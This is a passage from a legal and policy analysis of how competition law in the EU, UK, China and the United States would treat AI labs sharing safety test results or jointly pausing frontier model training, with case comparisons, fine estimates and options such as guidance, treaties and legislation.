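The labs might still hold out longer than the insurers did. A conditional pause assures each lab that its rivals have stopped too, which could be worth billions of dollars to a lab that would otherwise feel forced to race. A lab that believed its next model could escape human control would have an even better reason to stay in the agreement. But the lab would pay the whole legal bill, while much of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe would go to people outside it.

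### What lasted after the alliances closed

The three alliances lost their shared commitments, but much of their technical work survived. The insurers' forum still develops ways to measure emissions, and the banks' guidance on targets outlived their alliance. This is encouraging for Agreement A, because sharing test results and methods resembles the work that survived. The labs would still need to keep any common limit on development out of the agreement, since the attorneys general mainly attacked the insurers' targets, not their methods.

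Insurers could also leave and keep their own climate policies, as SCOR did. Labs would find this harder. An insurer that declines to cover Arctic drilling reduces its own share of the risk whatever its competitors do, whereas the Anthropic Institute expected that a pause by one lab would mostly change which company was ahead.

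## Whether the strictest regime sets the limit for everyone

Two cases partly support the view that a worldwide agreement is lawful only if the strictest competition law allows it. China's objection ended the P3 shipping alliance even on Atlantic routes, and hostile officials in some American states helped end a UN-backed alliance of insurers. If that view is right, an American waiver would achieve little, because another authority could still stop the labs from agreeing to pause.

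### How the cases compare

| Case | Who acted | Link with that state | Main excuse | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood pulp | EU | Producers sold to European buyers at coordinated prices | US law permitted the export association | The association stayed lawful in the United States |
| Intel and Lenovo | EU | Lenovo planned to sell the delayed notebooks in Europe | Intel delivered the chips outside Europe | The deals ended before the EU's decision |
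| Car recycling | UK | Carmakers carried out part of the cartel in Britain | Data protection law, as a reason to withhold documents | The EU announced its own fines on the same day |
| Car carriers | China | The lines served Chinese ports | Little, and three lines reported themselves | Other authorities pursued the same industry |
| Air cargo | EU | Surcharges raised the cost of imports | Foreign regulators required coordination | The cartel had ended before the EU's decision |
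| Vitamin C | American buyers, in US courts | Exporters sold to the United States | China said it had ordered the cartel | China defended the exporters, who won in 2021 |
| P3 | China | Ships on the Asia–Europe route called at Chinese ports | Efficiency, with offers to change the plan | The lines abandoned it everywhere |
| Net-zero insurers | US state attorneys general | Members did business in American states | Members set their own targets | The alliance closed worldwide without a judgment |

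In every case the parties did business in the state that acted, or supplied someone who did. None of the cases involved action by a state where the parties had almost no customers, as is true of the American labs in mainland China. Government orders helped the vitamin C exporters and, for their contacts in Dubai, the airlines, but mere permission from another state did not protect anyone.

Only P3 and the insurers' alliance ended everywhere because of objections in one country. The shipping lines could have kept their Atlantic routes, and the insurers could have left American business out of their promises, but they probably thought a smaller agreement was not worth the trouble. A price cartel is easier to split by region, since pulp producers could stop coordinating in Europe and continue in South America.

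The cases are also a biased sample, because an agreement that nobody challenges produces no judgment. Maersk and MSC formed a smaller alliance after P3 failed, and it passed every review it needed. One state can end an agreement worldwide, but these cases are poor evidence of how often that happens.

### Three agreements under four laws

This table covers only whether each law applies. A law can apply to an agreement and still allow it.

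| Law | Agreement A (shared test results) | Agreement B (conditional pause) | Agreement C (the same pause, pledged at a summit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Probably not. Fairly sure, unless the results reveal rivals' release plans. | Yes during a pause, almost certainly. Before one, it depends on how likely the trigger is. | Same as B. The labs' European customers matter, not the place of the summit. |
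| UK | Possibly. It depends on whether London staff take part and whether the exchange restricts competition. | Yes during a pause, almost certainly. Probably before one too, because the labs intend to carry it out. | Same as B, unless a minister excludes the pledge. |
| China | Almost certainly not, because the labs have so few customers there. | Probably not. Less sure if cloud companies resell the models there. | Probably not, but almost certainly yes if a Chinese lab signs. |
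| United States | Yes, certainly. The labs sign it and carry it out there. | Yes, certainly, for the same reason. | Yes, almost certainly. American labs would pause in America, wherever they made the pledge. |

Agreement A would probably be lawful under all four laws if the labs kept to its terms. Agreement B would be at serious risk in the United States, the EU and the UK. Agreement C contains the same restriction as Agreement B, and the summit makes it easier to prove but not much easier to defend.

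### The ceiling argument

The argument that the strictest law sets a ceiling for everyone has four steps:

1. A pause cannot be divided by country.
2. Each competition law applies independently of the others.
3. Permission under one law does not bind the authorities or courts that apply another.
4. The labs therefore need every applicable law to allow the pause, so the strictest one decides.

The first step is true of training but not of release. Technology companies already launch products at different times in different places. In 2024 Meta kept a new AI model out of the EU and Apple delayed its AI features there, and both blamed European rules. The labs could likewise exclude the EU and the UK from Agreement B's release ban, leaving each lab to decide alone whether to sell a finished model there. That would remove the term that most clearly brings the agreement under European law, but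 it would also allow the dangerous model to be released. The training ban can't have a European exception, because a model trained for Europeans would exist for everyone else too.

Even for training, the strictest regime limits only agreements to pause. Each lab could still stop alone, and governments could still order all of them to stop. Without an agreement, though, the labs would lose the assurance that their rivals will stop too.

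The third step holds for waivers and other permissions, but not for binding orders that leave firms no choice. The second step is correct, but it proves less than it seems to because each law has its own exemptions.

### Whether EU law might exempt a pause

In 1999 the European Commission exempted an agreement that openly limited production. Washing machine makers with almost the whole European market had agreed to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient models. The Commission estimated that the benefit to society from lower pollution was more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. This decision, *CECED*, is probably the labs' best European precedent, because the Commission counted a benefit that went well beyond the buyers.

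The comparison has weaknesses. The manufacturers gave up their worst machines and kept competing to make better ones, whereas Agreement B stops the labs from developing better models. Engineers could also calculate the manufacturers' electricity savings with more confidence than anyone can calculate how much a six-month pause reduces the risk of catastrophe.

The labs would have to show that the restriction was indispensable. The Commission could reply that the AI Act already requires each lab to reduce systemic risks, so no agreement is needed. The labs could fairly answer that the Act does not make them all stop when one lab's model fails a test. Substantial competition must also remain, which is difficult to show when the four labs have 80 per cent of the market. But they would keep competing to sell their existing models, and the pause would be short. In the sustainability chapter of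 its 2023 guidelines, the Commission accepts that competitors may sometimes end competition for a limited time if it can recover fully afterwards.

An exemption for Agreement B is therefore possible but unlikely. It would be easier to obtain if outsiders controlled the trigger and the labs could show that stopping separately had failed.

### Who would enforce the strictest rule

The fourth step assumes that someone will enforce the strictest law. In September 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, publicly supported an AI slowdown. According to The Next Web's *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (2026), she told the European Parliament that the EU would arrange talks with the major labs on how public authorities could support their efforts, but gave no date. The Commission would find it awkward to encourage those efforts and then fine the labs for them.

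Its competition officials sound less enthusiastic. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was more suspicious. He doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

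Authorities are already investigating other parts of the AI industry. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes American and European scrutiny of Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face for almost $13 billion. This scrutiny means the authorities have staff who know the market, though it is weak evidence of how they would treat a safety pause.

The labs' rivals would also have reason to complain. Xinhua (2026) quotes the French developer Mistral accusing leading companies of using the moment to strengthen their position and promote rules that hurt competitors. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, saw an obvious self-interest in leading companies making everyone behind them slow down so that they can stay first. The Commission's goodwill would not be enough, because national authorities in EU member states can also enforce Article 101 unless the Commission takes over the case, and customers can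 sue without any authority's permission.

A six-month pause might be over before an ordinary investigation had properly begun. But the Commission can order firms to suspend conduct while it investigates, if the case is urgent and competition risks serious and irreparable damage. In 2019 it took about four months to impose such an order on the chip maker Broadcom. It could order the labs to suspend their agreement, though not to resume training. If they refused, it could fine each lab up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a lab with annual turnover of $50 billion, that is at most about $6.8 million a day.

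The limit is therefore set by the strictest law that has a real link to the agreement and someone willing to use it. China's effects rule is the broadest as written but probably matters least to labs with hardly any customers there. For Agreement B, the strictest law today is probably American. A US court could hold the pause illegal without considering its safety benefits, and subscribers have already sued over statements that promised much less. European law would become the main obstacle only if Congress removed the American one.

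### What the labs could lose

Suppose one of the four labs had worldwide turnover of $50 billion last year, including $25 billion in the United States, $8 billion in the EU and $1.5 billion in the UK. It has no sales in China, and all its sales come from products affected by Agreement B. The agreement lasts one year, including a six-month pause, and customers would have valued the missing models at 4 per cent of what they paid during the pause.

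| Exposure | Legal maximum | Estimate for this lab |
|---|---|---|
| EU fine | 10% of worldwide turnover, or $5 billion | $2.56 billion |
| UK fine | 10% of worldwide turnover, or $5 billion | $300 million |
| Chinese fine | 10% of turnover, which might mean worldwide turnover, and up to five times that in extremely serious cases | At most 5 million yuan (about $0.7 million) |
| US damages | Three times the loss, with no cap | $1.5 billion for its own customers |
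| EU damages | The actual loss, with no cap | $160 million |
| UK damages | Normally the actual loss, with no cap | $30 million |

The EU estimate follows the Commission's guidelines on fines, which take up to 30 per cent of a firm's relevant European sales and multiply it by the number of years the infringement lasted. For cartels, the Commission adds a one-off amount of 15 to 25 per cent of those sales. At 16 per cent for each part, this lab would pay two amounts of $1.28 billion, or $2.56 billion in total. The UK estimate assumes a fine of 20 per cent of one year's UK sales. Either authority could set a lower fine, especially for a pause that the labs announced publicly.

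The lab's American customers paid it $12.5 billion during the pause and lost 4 per cent of that, or $500 million, which a US court would triple to $1.5 billion. But American law lets plaintiffs collect the whole group's damages from any one defendant, which then has no right to recover a share from the others. If the four labs together sell $75 billion a year in the United States, the trebled total is $4.5 billion, and a lab that refused to settle could end up paying most of it.

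Private claims are smaller in Europe because courts there generally award only the actual loss. They become easier to bring once the Commission has found an infringement, because courts in the EU must accept that finding. EU law also presumes that cartels cause harm, though the labs could try to rebut that presumption. In Britain, one representative can sue on behalf of all customers in a class who have not opted out.

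These estimates total about $4.55 billion, or 9 per cent of the lab's annual turnover, and the EU fine makes up more than half of the total. The total depends heavily on the assumptions. If customers lost only 1 per cent of the value, American damages would fall from $1.5 billion to $375 million, but the EU fine would stay the same because it depends on sales rather than harm. A lab might accept these costs to avoid a catastrophe, but it would struggle to justify them to shareholders who doubted the danger.

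Executives also risk prison, for up to ten years under the Sherman Act and up to five under Britain's cartel offence. Prosecutors would be unlikely to charge people over a public safety pause. The British offence does not apply if the parties publish the required details before carrying out their arrangement, an exception that would suit Agreement C.

### What authorities can promise in advance

The Commission could exempt the washing machine makers' agreement in 1999 because firms could then notify an agreement and request an exemption. The EU ended that system on 1 May 2004. The labs can now ask for an informal guidance letter on a new or unresolved question, including about an agreement they have not yet carried out, but the Commission can decline to answer. A letter does not bind national courts, though the Commission would not normally fine a firm that had relied on it in good faith.

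The Commission can answer quickly in an emergency. In April 2020, weeks into the pandemic, it sent a comfort letter to makers of generic medicines who wanted to cooperate to prevent shortages. But they were trying to increase supply, which is much easier to approve than a plan to reduce it. In July 2025 the Commission gave informal guidance on two other projects, including a plan by port operators to buy electric equipment together.

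Britain can offer the most protection, because a minister's exclusion order would remove the Chapter I prohibition itself. The CMA has promised not to fine firms that consult it first, but only for environmental agreements. China's Anti-Monopoly Law has no procedure for obtaining an exemption in advance, so the labs would have to get a State Council regulation or rely on informal assurances from SAMR.

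In the United States, the Justice Department can issue a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, and the FTC can give an advisory opinion. In 2014 the department approved a platform for companies to share information about cyber threats, which is a useful precedent for Agreement A. But such a letter would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing.

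American guidance on cooperation among competitors is also out of date. The DOJ and FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024 (DLA Piper, *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines*, 2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, asked them to include clear safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity in the replacement. The International Center for Law & Economics told the agencies that Anthropic has said more clarity would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards".

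The labs could get useful reassurance about Agreement A from all of these authorities except perhaps SAMR. For Agreement B, only a British order or legislation would give them much certainty.

### Whether the ceiling should be strict

If the strictest regime sets the limit for everyone, any one competition authority can stop an agreement. That makes a sham more likely to be stopped than if only one authority reviewed it, but it also makes a genuine safety pause more likely to be stopped. Suppose the American, European and British authorities each have a 60 per cent chance of stopping a pause that is really a cartel, and decide independently. The chance that at least one stops it is about 94 per cent. But if each also has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly stopping a genuine safety pause, the chance that at least one does so is about 49 per cent. Real authorities influence one another, so the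 true figures would be less extreme.

Which error matters more depends on the agreement. Many antitrust experts worry mainly about sham safety agreements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects anonymous answers from specialists, most of whom opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another objected to agencies weighing competition against any other public goal, since they might then consider whatever goals were fashionable. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disputes the need to coordinate, arguing that competition already gives labs a reason to build safely.

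These are good reasons to be strict about permanent limits and standards that newcomers must meet, but they are weaker reasons to be strict about a short pause that an independent evaluator controls. If authorities wrongly allow such a pause, customers wait six months for better products, whereas wrongly blocking one could cause far greater and irreversible harm if the evaluator was right about the danger. Because this comparison assumes the danger is real, an authority should want evidence of it from someone other than the labs before relying on the comparison.

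### Parallel guidance and joint clearance

Several authorities could raise the limit most quickly by publishing similar guidance. In March 2020 the EU's competition authorities jointly announced that they would not actively intervene against necessary and temporary cooperation to prevent shortages. A similar statement about AI could cover test results, incident warnings and the use of independent evaluators.

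The G7 might be a suitable forum because it includes the United States, the UK and the EU. Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announces a meeting in Paris on 4 December, but the meeting's stated subject was the inputs that AI developers need, not safety cooperation. Guidance is easy to revise as the technology changes, but this also makes it less reliable for labs planning two years ahead. It also does not bind private plaintiffs, and favourable European guidance did little to help the climate alliances.

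Joint clearance would go further. The labs would send one draft to several authorities, let them share confidential information, and ask for answers at about the same time. This would let the labs remove a troublesome term before signing. But no authority can clear an agreement on behalf of another, so the labs would still receive separate answers with different legal weight. If they promised to wait for every answer, the slowest or strictest authority would gain a veto it might not otherwise have. The labs would do better to include only authorities whose laws clearly apply, which for now would leave out SAMR.

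### Treaties and legislation

A treaty would help most if each country then passed a law requiring its own developers to pause, because a treaty alone would leave gaps. The EU's agreements with other countries rank below its founding treaties, which contain Article 101, so a summit treaty could not by itself suspend that article's prohibition. British ministers could use a treaty to justify an exclusion order, and Congress could implement the treaty in American law.

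Political interest in this approach grew in late 2026. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that, after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Von der Leyen thought working with Congress offered an opportunity but would take time. President Trump could still veto a law, and a pact without China would not bind Chinese developers.

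A country can also legislate without waiting for a treaty. If Congress required every American developer to stop training when an evaluator found a specified danger, the labs would not need to agree on anything. The law would also cover developers that would never have joined a voluntary pause. Because most leading labs are American, it would achieve much of what Agreement B is meant to achieve.

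The EU can do less by itself. Uuk describes an open letter urging EU leaders to ensure the AI Act is fully enforced, including through evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market. Those powers could keep a dangerous model away from Europeans without an agreement among labs, but they could not directly stop a training run in Texas.

Legislation has drawbacks too. A legislature may act too late, choose the wrong trigger or leave a bad rule in place for years, while labs can change a contract in a week. Large companies may also shape the law to suit themselves. Legislation is still the best solution for a worldwide halt to training, because voters can hold elected governments accountable for a decision that affects everyone, and each lab has to obey the law regardless of what its rivals do.

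### Narrower design

Until such laws exist, the labs can lower their risk by agreeing on less, which gives authorities less to object to. They could publish safety results instead of exchanging them privately, let an outside body choose the tests, and leave each lab to decide how to respond to a failed test.

Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) follows much of this approach. It lists six governments and ten companies that signed on 9 November 2026, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The list does not include the American, British or Chinese governments, or Google. The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise.

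Much of this resembles Agreement A but carries less legal risk, because customers and small developers can also read the published results, and leaving out sensitive details makes it harder for rivals to learn one another's plans. The common framework for managing risk needs more care, because if the companies used it to agree on a score above which none of them would release a model, they would be moving towards Agreement B.

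Narrow agreements may not change what labs do. A lab that has only promised to publish a worrying result can publish it and keep training. The Paris signatories also promised shutdown mechanisms, but *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

The labs could add some pressure without promising each other a pause. Each could separately adopt and publish its own stopping rule, give an evaluator access to check it, and let customers and governments see whether it followed the rule. As a precaution, no lab should make its rule depend on what its rivals do, or discuss the rule with them first. This would be weaker than Agreement B, but the labs could start immediately, without a US waiver or EU clearance.
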